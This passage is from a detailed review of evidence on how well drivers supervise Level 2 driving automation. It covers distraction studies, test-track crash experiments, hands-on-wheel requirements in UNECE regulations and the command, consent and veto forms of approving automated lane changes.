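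This agrees with most earlier work. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants in total. With Level 2 on, drivers were more likely to glance away from the road and do things unrelated to driving. Individual studies vary a lot, though. In one that followed 19 drivers for up to a year, they looked away more often and for longer in total, but their average glance was no longer than usual. In another, one group of 30 drivers did more visual and manual tasks with Level 2 on, but a second group of 120 did not.

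*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most detailed field studies, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers lent 29 people in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep hands on the wheel. The researchers trained the drivers, told them to use the car like their own, and filmed them between November 2016 and May 2019. Analysts then noted second by second whether the driver was doing something that required both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, operating the car's controls, eating or grooming.

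Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B between the two, and group C after both. The table shows the share of motorway time each group spent on such activities.

| | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
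| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but their distraction more than tripled as they got used to the system. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarizes this as more distraction in all three groups. It also describes a parallel study in which Tesla drivers learnt to keep the car's attention reminders from escalating.

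The Volvo results are less solid than that summary suggests. In weeks three and four, group A used Pilot Assist for a total of only 1.0 hour and group B for 0.6 hours. Group B's 24.7% is therefore about nine minutes of distraction, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar activities. For these activities combined, the difference from manual driving was statistically significant only for group B in the second half and group C in the first half.

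Group C supplied about 26 of the 31.5 hours with Pilot Assist, so it matters why its drivers behaved differently. They had new software, but the researchers had also recruited people who drove more on motorways and given them training that stressed the system's benefits. The study cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that drivers could still do plenty of other things under a rule requiring hands on the wheel.

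Researchers at MIT have also examined where drivers look when automation ends. In 2021 Alberto Morando and colleagues studied 290 cases of Tesla drivers switching Autopilot off on motorways in non-critical situations. The drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards. The pattern can reverse when the car ends the automation. Fourteen people each drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month, and the system disengaged itself 265 times. The share of glances at the road fell from 83% to 68% immediately afterwards, so a request to take over can itself draw the driver's eyes away from the traffic.

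### Drivers who kept watching

Other researchers have found that some drivers supervise fairly well, and the largest recent collection of takeovers, from November 2026, partly supports this. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers. They selected 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. In 65.6% of the selected takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged. Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead faster than a human driver would normally allow. Many of these drivers were evidently watching the traffic and judging how the car handled it.

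The best-known argument for this view comes from Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT (2019). They proposed measuring "functional vigilance", which is roughly whether drivers notice and respond when it matters, however often they look elsewhere. They examined nearly 19,000 occasions on which Tesla drivers switched Autopilot off, many of them in tricky situations, and concluded that trust in the system had not significantly reduced the drivers' functional vigilance. Early versions of Autopilot often needed correcting, which may have helped keep these drivers wary. If so, the finding may not hold for a system that rarely makes mistakes.

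*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful attempt at a fair comparison of driving with and without automation. The researchers lent 30 commuters around Salt Lake City a Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac for six to eight weeks. None had used Level 2 automation before. On one randomly chosen day each week, the drivers were told not to use the automation. Analysts who could not see whether it was on coded video from that day and one other day with similar weather, 297 hours in all.

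Cooper and colleagues compared Level 2 driving with stretches that people had chosen to drive by hand. As in most field studies, drivers using Level 2 showed more signs of fatigue, texted more and did more secondary tasks overall. When the comparison was instead with days when nobody was allowed to use automation, most of these differences were no longer statistically significant, and the only clear increase was in listening to the radio.

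### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably arises because drivers choose when to switch the system on. In Cooper and colleagues' study, drivers used it less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, when sensible people also put their phones away. Comparing automated with manual stretches of the same trip therefore partly compares easy roads with hard ones. This makes the automation appear to cause texting that would have happened anyway.

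The days without automation reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they included the difficult stretches of the commute, whereas people used Level 2 mostly on the easier ones. If anything, this should have exaggerated the effect of automation, so it is more striking that the difference was small. But 30 drivers are too few to rule out a moderate increase in distraction. The amount of texting on the days without automation fell between the amounts with Level 2 and in freely chosen manual driving, as one would expect if road conditions explained part of the gap and automation the rest.

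Klauer and colleagues compared times when Level 2 was on with times when it was available but off. Drivers could have used the system in both cases, but they still chose when to turn it on. The Volvo study has the same weakness. Drivers also choose whether to take part in a study. Some of Wang and Zhou's clips come from people who had installed recording software and contributed their own drives, and these enthusiasts may watch their cars more closely than most owners do.

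Novelty biases results the other way, since people behave cautiously in an unfamiliar car and a short study may catch only this cautious phase. The first two Volvo groups seem to fit this pattern closely. But Cooper and colleagues saw texting rise after the first week whether or not the automation was on, so part of what looks like growing trust in automation may be drivers getting used to a borrowed car with a camera pointing at them. The number of warnings from the Level 2 systems also rose over the weeks, which suggests that drivers relaxed their supervision, though Cooper and colleagues interpret this more generously, as drivers learning the system's limits. Even eight weeks is short compared with the years people own a car.

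Researchers also measure different things and call all of them attention. A common method is to give drivers a light, sound or vibration every few seconds and time how quickly they press a button. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), which supported the Utah research, reported that this test indicated a higher workload with Level 2 on, and suggested that drivers may have been paying more attention to the road. The reasoning is that a driver who is busy watching traffic has less capacity left for the button. But according to Vasta and Biondi, researchers in a 2018 study took worse performance on such a task as a sign of lower workload. Slower reactions over the course of a drive are also the usual sign of failing vigilance, so a slow press could mean that the driver is either busy or drowsy. Across the studies that they pooled, Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in workload.

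Glances are easier to interpret but can also mislead. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) had people do visual tasks of different lengths and then showed them a road scene (*Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*). The time they had spent looking away did not affect how often or how fast they spotted an imminent hazard. This suggests that drivers can detect hazards after a long glance away, but only once they look back at the road. The study also tested only whether people see a hazard, whereas most of the test-track drivers who hit a stationary object said they had not realised in time that they needed to act.

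Based on this evidence, Level 2 probably leads many drivers to look away from the road more, though by less than simple comparisons suggest. It is much less certain whether they compensate by looking back at the right moments.

### What this says about rare emergencies

The field studies are too small to contain many emergencies. If a dangerous situation that the car fails to handle came up once in every 1,000 hours of Level 2 driving, the 124 hours of automated driving that Cooper and colleagues coded would have about a 12% chance of including at least one. The chance would be about 3% for the 31.5 hours with Pilot Assist in the Volvo study, so neither study could show which drivers would cope with such a situation.

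Collections of takeovers, such as Wang and Zhou's clips and the Autopilot disengagements that Fridman and colleagues examined, are large enough to include more close calls, but they leave out occasions when the driver should have stepped in and didn't. Most of these probably end harmlessly, because the other car brakes or there happens to be room. To work out how often drivers miss something, researchers would have to search the rest of the recordings for hazards that drivers didn't react to.

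Rare emergencies are hard to study in experiments. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* explains that researchers need many repetitions to measure responses reliably, but people who face the same failure repeatedly become practised at it. Surprising each driver only once avoids this practice effect but yields only one observation per person. Greenlee and colleagues' follow-up presented roughly one or two dangerous vehicles a minute. Real drivers may wait months for one, which should make them worse at spotting it, but they usually also have more than a third of a second to see it. Nobody knows which difference matters more, so the 30% drop can't be converted into a rate of missed hazards on the road.

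Even a reliable measure of inattention would not be enough to show whether Level 2 makes driving more dangerous, because the car deals with some hazards by itself. Reagan and colleagues make this point about their own results. If drivers using the system missed five times as many hazards as they would when driving manually, but the car handled nine in ten hazards without help, there would be half as many crashes (5 × 0.1 = 0.5). If the car handled only half of the hazards, there would be two and a half times as many crashes (5 × 0.5 = 2.5).

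## Hands on the wheel

A car cannot directly measure whether its driver is paying attention to the traffic, but it can usually detect whether someone is holding the steering wheel. Regulators have therefore required drivers of Level 2 cars to keep their hands on it. On the test track, this requirement had no detectable effect on how many drivers crashed, but a hand on the wheel may help more in other emergencies, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

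### How long a driver may let go

UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment, set limits for lane-keeping systems before Regulation No. 171 existed. Australia copied one version into its vehicle standards (Federal Register of Legislation, 2018). Whenever the system is steering at more than about 10 km/h, the car must be able to detect whether the driver is holding the wheel. Within 15 seconds of the driver letting go, a picture of hands on a steering wheel must appear, and within 30 seconds of letting go, the hands or the wheel in the picture must turn red and a warning sound must start. No more than 30 seconds after the sound starts, the system must switch itself off and sound a different alarm for at least five seconds, or until the driver takes hold again.

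UNECE shortened these times in the original text of Regulation No. 171. Above 10 km/h, the car must first ask for hands on the wheel within 5 seconds of the driver letting go, though it may wait up to 5 seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must add a sound, a vibration or both within 10 seconds. Within another 10 seconds, it must begin bringing itself to a stop. One hand on the wheel satisfies the request.

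At 130 km/h, a common motorway speed limit in Europe, a car covers about 36 metres every second. The table shows the latest time each step may happen after the driver lets go, and how far the car has travelled by then.

| | Regulation No. 79 | Regulation No. 171, original text | Regulation No. 171, driver looking at the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 15 s (540 m) | 5 s (180 m) | 10 s (360 m) |
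| Stronger warning | 30 s (1,080 m) | 15 s (540 m) | 20 s (720 m) |
| Final step | 60 s (2,170 m): the system switches off | 25 s (900 m): the car starts to stop | 30 s (1,080 m): the car starts to stop |

The final step matters most if the driver has fallen asleep or lost consciousness. Under Regulation No. 79, the system could stop steering and leave nobody in control, whereas Regulation No. 171 requires it to stop the car.

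For an alert driver, the first row matters more. Even 5 seconds is longer than the roughly 3 seconds that the test-track drivers had to react. A driver can therefore let go, meet a hazard and crash before a hands-on request is due. The rule can encourage a habit of holding the wheel, but it cannot ensure that the driver is holding it when needed.

By allowing the extra 5 seconds to a driver who is watching the road, UNECE already treated looking at the road as a partial substitute for holding the wheel. It went further in the next version of Regulation No. 171, which added requirements for hands-free operation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), a summary of a proposal by Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

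### How a car detects hands

Under Regulation No. 79, the manufacturer chooses the sensor and must explain to the testing service how it works. Two kinds of sensor are common.

A torque sensor measures the twisting force the driver applies to the steering wheel. Cars with electric power steering already use one to set how much the motor helps the driver turn. While the system is steering, a hand resting on the rim slightly resists or adds to the movement, and the sensor registers the difference. Because the sensor detects force rather than contact, a driver who holds the wheel lightly on a straight road may get a hands-on request with their hands already in place. If they then push too hard, the car treats the push as steering and may stop assisting.

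Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, found both problems in interviews with 103 Tesla users, apparently the same interviews that Suryana and colleagues analysed. One driver got a hands-off warning while resting a hand on the wheel. Another found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. A third called the required movement "the nudging" and had sometimes forgotten it while listening to music or talking on the phone. That driver seems to have thought of it as a chore separate from watching the road.

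A word search of the interview transcripts found six mentions of the system switching off even though the driver was supervising, and ten of drivers switching it off by applying the wrong amount of force. These are counts of passages, not of drivers or trips, so they don't show how often the sensors are wrong.

A capacitive sensor detects touch through a conductive layer in the rim that stores a small electric charge. A hand on the rim changes how much charge the layer can hold. The sensor can register a light touch without any steering force, so relaxed drivers should get fewer needless warnings. Thick gloves can prevent the sensor from detecting a hand. Drivers can fool both kinds of sensor, and Nordhoff cites research in which some Autopilot users pretended to be attentive.

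### The reasoning behind the rule

The argument for requiring hands on the wheel has three premises:

1. The car can detect whether the driver's hands are on the wheel.
2. A driver whose hands are on the wheel is ready to take over.
3. A driver who is ready to take over will respond in time.

If all three were true, warning drivers who let go would be enough to get timely responses from them.

Cars can probably detect when a driver's hands are off the wheel well enough to support a rule. False alarms annoy drivers and a few people cheat, but most drivers who let go for long will get a warning.

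The other two premises depend on what "ready" means. It can mean that the driver's hands are in position to steer, or that the driver has also understood that the car will not deal with a problem. Holding the wheel shows only the first. If being ready includes understanding, a ready driver will usually respond in time, but holding the wheel is not good evidence of being ready. If it means only having hands in position, experiments are needed to find out whether ready drivers respond in time.

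### A hidden obstacle after thirty minutes

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, with 76 drivers, the car neither avoided an obstacle nor warned of it. Pipkorn and colleagues later used the videos of these 76 drivers to time their reactions.

The drivers sat in a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 km/h on a rural test track near Gothenburg, Sweden. A test leader and a safety driver sat in the back. Sixteen drivers had read instructions beforehand, and the other 60 had attended a classroom session. All had learnt that they might have to step in, for example because of potholes or objects in the lane.

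Thirty of the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. If they let go for more than 5 seconds, a message appeared on the display, and after 10 seconds a sound played as well. These warning times are at least as strict as those in the original text of Regulation No. 171. The other 46 drivers did not have to hold the wheel. Drivers in both groups received reminders if they looked away from the road for too long or too often.

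After 30 minutes of reliable driving, the Volvo came over a crest and the obstacle, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag, first became visible about 11 seconds ahead. About three seconds later, the car in front hid it from view. That car then swerved out of the lane when the Volvo was about 60 metres from the obstacle.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. The table compares the groups. The times are medians, in seconds before reaching the obstacle, so a larger number means an earlier reaction.

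| | Hit the obstacle | First sign of surprise | Started steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to hold the wheel | 9 of 30 (30%) | 7.46 s | 1.31 s |
| Did not have to hold it | 12 of 46 (26%) | 7.62 s* | 1.58 s* |
| High trust in the automation | 21 of 46 (46%) | 7.57 s | 1.10 s |
| Low trust in the automation | 0 of 26 (0%) | 7.34 s | 1.91 s |

*From the 30 of these drivers who had attended the classroom session.

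The hands-on requirement had no detectable effect. Drivers who had to hold the wheel started steering about a quarter of a second later than the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.53). Nearly all of them followed the rule, with 28 of the 30 already holding the wheel 13.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. Nine of the 30 crashed, so at least seven of those who crashed had their hands on the wheel at that point.

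All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds before the obstacle. Yet about a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. The 55 who avoided the obstacle had all started steering at least a second before reaching it.

Of the 30 drivers who encountered the inflatable car, 29 steered to avoid it but eight hit it, so at least seven must have steered too late or too little. With the smaller garbage bag, drivers showed surprise about two seconds later on average but did not start steering significantly later.

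### Waiting for the car to act

Trust mattered much more than hand position. After the drive, each driver rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 drivers as high trust, 26 as low trust and four as in between. Everyone who crashed was in the high-trust group.

High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers started steering 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that time. Among drivers who started with their hands off the wheel, those with high trust also took hold of it more than a second later than those with low trust. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

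Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register and responds when the prediction is wrong. An obstacle appears to grow as the car approaches it, and people driving by hand brake or steer when it grows faster than they expected. People who expect the car to brake for them let it grow for longer before they react. They can be watching the obstacle with their hands on the wheel and still be waiting when it is too late to steer around it. An earlier simulator study is consistent with this. When adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a distance from the car in front, failed without warning, drivers using it braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control.

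If this is right, holding the wheel doesn't help because it speeds up the driver's movement, while these drivers were slow to decide. Victor and colleagues similarly conclude that engagement depends more on understanding the need to act than on looking at the road or holding the wheel. They recommend that carmakers either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to take the lead.

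The evidence on trust is limited because the researchers couldn't assign drivers a level of trust, as they had assigned the hands-on rule, and asked about it only after the emergency. Drivers who had just hit the inflatable car had a good reason to say they had trusted the automation. The steering times are harder to dismiss because they come from the videos, but Pipkorn and colleagues still treat the link as an association, not as proof that trust caused the crashes.

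Trust also cannot fully explain the crashes, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. They tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, though the difference did not meet Pipkorn and colleagues' strict threshold for statistical significance. Attention several seconds before the emergency began probably mattered too. Just before the obstacle first came into view, drivers who later crashed were looking at the road about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the others.

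### What the experiments could have missed

The experiments included only 76 drivers, too few to rule out a real effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hands-on requirement, based on the crash counts, runs from 17 percentage points fewer crashes to 25 points more. The results are therefore consistent with the rule cutting the crash rate from 26% to about 9%, or nearly doubling it. However, holding the wheel is very unlikely to prevent nearly all such crashes, because nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed.

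The two groups also differed somewhat. The drivers who were free to let go of the wheel included all 16 from the earlier experiment, who had received less thorough instructions and had already seen the car drift out of its lane halfway through the drive. The comparison of steering times avoids this problem by including only drivers from the later experiment, but that leaves just 30 in each group.

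More important for regulators, everyone in the experiments received reminders to watch the road. The experiments therefore tested only what a hands-on rule adds when the car already checks the driver's eyes. Many cars approved under Regulation No. 79 had a hands-on rule without those checks. Without reminders to look up, drivers who have to hold the wheel might watch the road more than those who don't.

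The drivers were all Volvo employees, though none worked on developing automation, and most had received more training than a typical car buyer. They drove on a test track with no other traffic and knew they were in a study. All this should have made them more careful than ordinary owners, so 28% may understate the problem. But hitting a garbage bag on a test track is not very frightening, and some drivers may have been more willing to wait and see what the car would do than they would be on a motorway.

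Finally, both experiments used the same emergency, a stationary object straight ahead. The drivers could see it briefly 11 seconds in advance, and most showed surprise well before the car in front swerved away. Those with their hands in their laps had time to get ready, so this was a poor test of the most obvious advantage of holding the wheel, not having to reach for it.

### Where a hand may help

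If a driver takes half a second to reach for the wheel, the car covers about 18 metres at 130 km/h, or 7 metres at 50 km/h, before the driver can begin to steer. Lucian Capellaro, a Los Angeles commuter whom InsideEVs interviewed about the new Mercedes system, said that a hand on the wheel would shorten his reaction to "something crazy happening". The half-second matters only if the driver would otherwise have been ready to steer. A driver who is still waiting for the car to act loses nothing by having to reach for the wheel later, and one who sees trouble coming can reach for it while deciding what to do. The delay should be most harmful when an attentive driver faces something completely sudden.

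The clearest example is a car that steers wrongly. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, leaving 0.8 metres on each side. If the system suddenly steers it sideways at one metre per second, it reaches the line in 0.8 seconds. A driver with their hands in their lap could hardly take hold of the wheel in that time, let alone work out what has happened. A driver holding the wheel would feel it move and might resist by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues point to this possibility and warn that their results may not apply when a car drifts out of its lane or its steering fails.

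Such errors do happen. Nordhoff's word search found 18 mentions of erratic steering and 11 of the car steering towards traffic in the next lane, all involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta. One driver said that when the car pulled the wheel hard, "you can stop it instantly". Another had one hand on the wheel and an elbow on the armrest when the car swerved hard enough to bend their wrist and pull their arm off it. A hand on the wheel let both drivers feel immediately what the car was doing, but a relaxed grip may be too weak to stop a swerve.

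Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Robert Llaneras and colleagues in which the car silently drifted out of its lane. Drivers intervened more successfully under a rule that made them hold the wheel if they ignored reminders to watch the road. This is some of the best evidence for a hands-on rule, but having to hold the wheel was also a penalty for ignoring a reminder. The threat of that penalty may have improved drivers' attention, whether or not they were holding the wheel.

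Hands-on rules might also keep drivers off their phones, since a driver holding the wheel can't type with both hands. Pipkorn and colleagues consider this plausible but call for more research. However, one hand is enough to satisfy the rule, and Regulation No. 79 also allowed drivers to let go completely for up to 15 seconds without a warning, long enough to type a short reply. Drivers in the Volvo field study by IIHS and MIT still did other things despite a hands-on rule, though they might have done even more without it.

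### Why Mercedes wants a hand on the wheel in town

Jörg Burzer's main argument for the Mercedes rule, that city traffic is more chaotic than highway traffic, fits the evidence fairly well. In town, a driver has to deal with cyclists, parked cars and oncoming traffic at close range, often by making a small steering correction. Someone already holding the wheel can do this sooner. But the only traffic in either test-track experiment was the car in front, so the benefit in town remains a reasonable guess.

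Burzer's other reasons are weaker. He points to the driver's responsibility at Level 2, but that is just as great on the highways where Mercedes lets drivers take their hands off. He also cites the preferences of European customers, which show what people will accept or what makes them feel safe, but not whether the rule prevents crashes. When InsideEVs asked why someone would choose this system over one that allows hands-free driving everywhere, Burzer kept returning to regulations and the SAE levels.

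Owners' habits could matter as well. Mharlon Barrientos, a Tesla driver in Indianapolis, told InsideEVs that he used to hover a hand near the wheel on city streets until he came to trust the system, and now drives fully hands-off there. Without a hands-on rule, drivers like him stop being ready to steer as their trust grows. A rule would keep their hands on the wheel, even if they trusted the system just as much.

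### Studies of hands-free driving

fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023) investigated whether taking their hands off the wheel leads drivers to stop paying attention. If it did, that would be a strong reason to forbid hands-off driving. The German carmakers' association, the VDA, commissioned the project from fka, an engineering company in Aachen, which worked with RWTH Aachen University, the Technical University of Munich and its own American subsidiary. At the time, Germany required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel while supervising a car that was steering itself.

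Between August 2021 and November 2022, the researchers ran four simulator studies in Germany and the United States and a road test around Munich. The road test compared hands-on systems already on sale with hands-off prototypes. The researchers also surveyed experienced users and analysed existing recordings of everyday driving.

They found that drivers of hands-free systems looked at the road at least as much as drivers of hands-on systems and took no longer to intervene when the system reached its limits. Simply being allowed to let go did not increase misuse, such as doing other things at the wheel. Measures of how dangerous situations became were similar for both kinds of system, as were drivers' impressions of safety.

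The hands-free systems monitored the driver's eyes, whereas the hands-on systems monitored the hands, so these results don't show that hand position makes no difference. If eye monitoring improves attention and letting go of the wheel reduces it, the two effects could cancel out. fka acknowledges this by making its conclusion about misuse conditional on gaze monitoring, which it describes as a way to compensate for the physical disadvantage of having the hands off the wheel. The project therefore supports replacing hand monitoring with eye monitoring, but not removing hand monitoring without a replacement.

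The Swedish experiments fill part of this gap because all their drivers received reminders to watch the road, but only some had to hold the wheel. The experiments showed no sign that holding the wheel helped, but they tested only one kind of emergency and had too few drivers to rule out a moderate benefit. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite two earlier studies by Frederik Naujoks and colleagues, in which drivers who were free to let go of the wheel coped no worse when the car warned them of a problem. Most of those drivers kept touching the wheel anyway, so the results are less informative about driving with hands in the lap.

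The VDA's members had an interest in the outcome because they wanted to know what they would have to do to sell hands-free systems at home. Experts from these companies proposed the five questions that the project investigated, and some important situations, such as a driver suddenly falling ill, were outside its focus. fka presented the main findings to an international working group on driver assistance in January 2023. The companies' involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, and two universities also took part in the work. Research by carmakers doesn't always favour their products, either. All six people who wrote the 2018 paper worked for Volvo, and they reported that more than a quarter of the drivers in a Volvo crashed.

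### One car with two rules

Some cars, including those with the new Mercedes system, require hands on the wheel in some places but not in others. In *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* (2024), Schömig, Kremer and colleagues from BMW and the Würzburg Institute for Traffic Sciences describe a risk this creates. If a driver tries to switch on hands-free driving where it isn't available, the car may switch on its hands-on mode instead. If the driver doesn't notice and lets go, the car could reach a bend it cannot steer through without help.

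The car can also switch between the two modes by itself during a trip, and the driver must then realise that their duty has changed. A driver leaving a motorway in a car like the Mercedes must take hold of the wheel just as the traffic becomes more complicated. Schömig and colleagues' procedure uses a driving simulator to test whether people understand the car's messages about these changes, such as a symbol of hands holding a wheel, but it does not measure whether they drive safely.

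fka found that hands-free systems caused no more confusion of this kind than hands-on ones, provided that drivers had received information beforehand about their role and how the system worked. People who borrow or rent a car may not have received any. For them, the hands-on request may be the first explanation of the rule, and under the original text of Regulation No. 171 it can come as much as 10 seconds after they let go.

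## Turn signals and other ways of approving a manoeuvre

A hand on the wheel shows that somebody is in a position to steer, but not where they want to go, so regulators also rely on inputs that express the driver's wishes for lane changes and other manoeuvres. Depending on the system, the driver must command the manoeuvre, must confirm it, or only gets a chance to stop it. Requiring a command or confirmation keeps the car in its lane if the driver isn't responding. Such an input is weaker evidence that the driver has checked the road, because moving a stalk takes less attention than looking in the mirror.

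### Two jobs for one light

A turn signal shows other road users what a car is about to do. In a car that can change lanes by itself, the driver can also use it to request a lane change. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) combined these uses by requiring the driver to start the lane change by deliberately switching on the indicator. The system must then respond at once. Anyone who saw such a car signal before an automated lane change could infer that a person had decided on it.

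That inference no longer holds under Regulation No. 171. UNECE kept the indicator as the first step of a lane change but dropped the words requiring a deliberate action by the driver, and the system now has to switch the indicator on and off. The driver may have moved the stalk, or may only have approved a suggestion on the display. The indicator still warns following drivers, but an investigator who wants to know who decided on the lane change would need a record of the driver's inputs.

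Combining the two jobs was also impractical in dense traffic, where people often signal and then wait for someone to make room. Under Regulation No. 79 the car had to start crossing the line within five seconds of the driver signalling or abandon the attempt, so a driver who needed longer had to start again. In 2018 trade associations for carmakers and their suppliers proposed a "two-step" alternative, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and UNECE added a version of it in 2020. It lets the driver signal to other road users first and tell the car to go later. The Netherlands had objected to allowing seven seconds for the second step, GlobalAutoRegs reports, because the one-step version allowed only five.

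### Command: the driver starts it

Regulation No. 79 restricts commanded lane changes to roads that have at least two lanes in the car's direction of travel, a physical barrier against oncoming traffic, and no pedestrians or cyclists. To show that its rear sensors work, the system must also detect a moving object far behind the car before its first lane change after each engine start.

Once the driver signals, the car waits at least one second before it moves towards the line, and its front wheel reaches the line three to five seconds after the signal. The driver gets a warning if they are not holding the steering wheel by the third second. If their hands are still off it when the front wheel reaches the line, the system has to cancel the lane change. The driver can also cancel by switching the indicator off.

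A command to change lanes is informative about the driver's attention if the driver has perceived both a reason to move and a gap to move into. The driver has almost certainly perceived a reason, because UNECE counts a manoeuvre as driver-initiated only if the driver commands it without a prior request from the system. Someone who signals to pass a lorry, for example, has probably noticed the lorry. It is much less certain that the driver has perceived a gap, because the stalk works whether or not the driver has looked in the mirror.

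The driver should also have seen any sign that forbids overtaking. When the driver initiates a manoeuvre, UNECE expects the system to help carry it out but not to ensure that it is legal.

### Consent: the car proposes it

In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the display shows a proposal, and the driver must have enough time to respond. If the driver doesn't confirm, the car stays in its lane.

UNECE also requires the system to screen its own proposals. It may propose a manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason, and never one that crosses a forbidden line or that it predicts would make other road users brake unreasonably. After the driver confirms, it must check again that the path is clear and the reason still exists. The screening should remove most bad proposals before the driver sees them, so drivers get little practice in refusing.

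To give informed consent, the driver must have noticed the car's message, understood the reason for the manoeuvre and seen the gap in traffic. Pressing a button requires only noticing the message. A driver who commands a lane change needs their own reason for it, while one who confirms a change the car has proposed can rely on the car's reason.

One confirmation can also cover a series of connected manoeuvres, such as a lane change and a turn at a junction. The driver may not yet be able to see the traffic at the junction when they confirm, so their confirmation of the turn shows at most that they agree with the route.

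### Veto: the car goes ahead unless the driver objects

In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the driver gets notice but doesn't have to do anything. The original text of Regulation No. 171 specified this notice at least three seconds in advance "where possible" and left the detailed requirements blank. UNECE later deleted the references to these manoeuvres from the text to prevent misreadings, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

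The next version, from 2025, allows system-initiated lane changes on motorways while the driver's hands are on the wheel. MLIT's *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について（UN-R171 関係）* (2025), a briefing from Japan's transport ministry, adds that none may start during an eyes-on request. *Who Is in Control?*, a post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, says the driver must first get at least three seconds of continuous visual warning, together with a sound or vibration, and must be able to reject the lane change during that time.

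A driver's silence is informative only if the driver would have objected to a bad lane change. That requires the driver to have noticed the message, understood what the car was about to do, checked the mirror and had time to respond. A driver who has done all this and is content gives the car no input, but neither does one who is thinking about something else.

Driver monitoring can rule out some inattentive drivers, since the original text forbids the car to start a manoeuvre while it detects that the driver is disengaged. But a driver who looks straight ahead counts as visually engaged, and one who has looked away can count as re-engaged after as little as a fifth of a second. UNECE gives a request to check the mirrors as an example of what the system might display, but a driver who ignores such a request can still count as engaged.

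### A fast car in the mirror

Suppose a car is doing 100 km/h behind a lorry on a German motorway without a speed limit. In the overtaking lane, another car is coming up from behind at 180 km/h. Regulation No. 79 has a formula for how far behind that car must be when the lane change begins:

critical distance = (v₂ − v₁) × 0.4 + (v₂ − v₁)² ÷ (2 × 3) + v₁ × 1

Here v₁ is the speed of the car changing lanes and v₂ is the speed of the car behind, both in metres per second. The first term is how much the gap shrinks in the 0.4 seconds before the driver behind brakes. The second is how much it shrinks while that driver slows to v₁, braking at a moderate 3 m/s². The last term leaves a gap of one second between the cars.

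With v₁ = 27.8 and v₂ = 50 metres per second, the critical distance is 8.9 + 82.3 + 27.8 = 119 metres. But UNECE capped v₂ in this formula at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, which reduces the critical distance to 43 metres. The system could therefore pull out with the fast car 60 metres behind, even if its sensors had measured the car's speed correctly.

Regulation No. 171 drops the cap for vehicles that the system has detected. The system would then block the lane change if the fast car were 60 metres behind, even if the driver had missed the mirror check. If the sensors detect nothing, however, the system has to allow only for a car just beyond their range travelling at up to 130 km/h. Suppose the sensors reach 80 metres back, more than the 55 metres that Regulation No. 79 requires as a minimum. If the fast car is 90 metres behind when the front wheel reaches the line, the system may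 go ahead, because 80 metres is more than the 43 metres needed for a car at 130 km/h. The sensors would detect the fast car about half a second later, after the lane change had begun. The driver behind would have to brake at about 4.6 m/s² to keep a one-second gap, and harder if they took longer than 0.4 seconds to react.

At 90 metres, only the driver can prevent the lane change. The table shows what happens under each form of input.

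| | Driver sees the fast car and judges its speed correctly | Driver wants to overtake but skips the mirror | Driver is not following the traffic or the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Does not signal, or cancels | Car pulls out | Car stays in its lane |
| Consent | Does not confirm | Car pulls out | Car stays in its lane, unless the driver confirms by reflex |
| Veto | Rejects the lane change, if there is time | Car pulls out | Car pulls out, unless the monitoring detects that the driver is disengaged |

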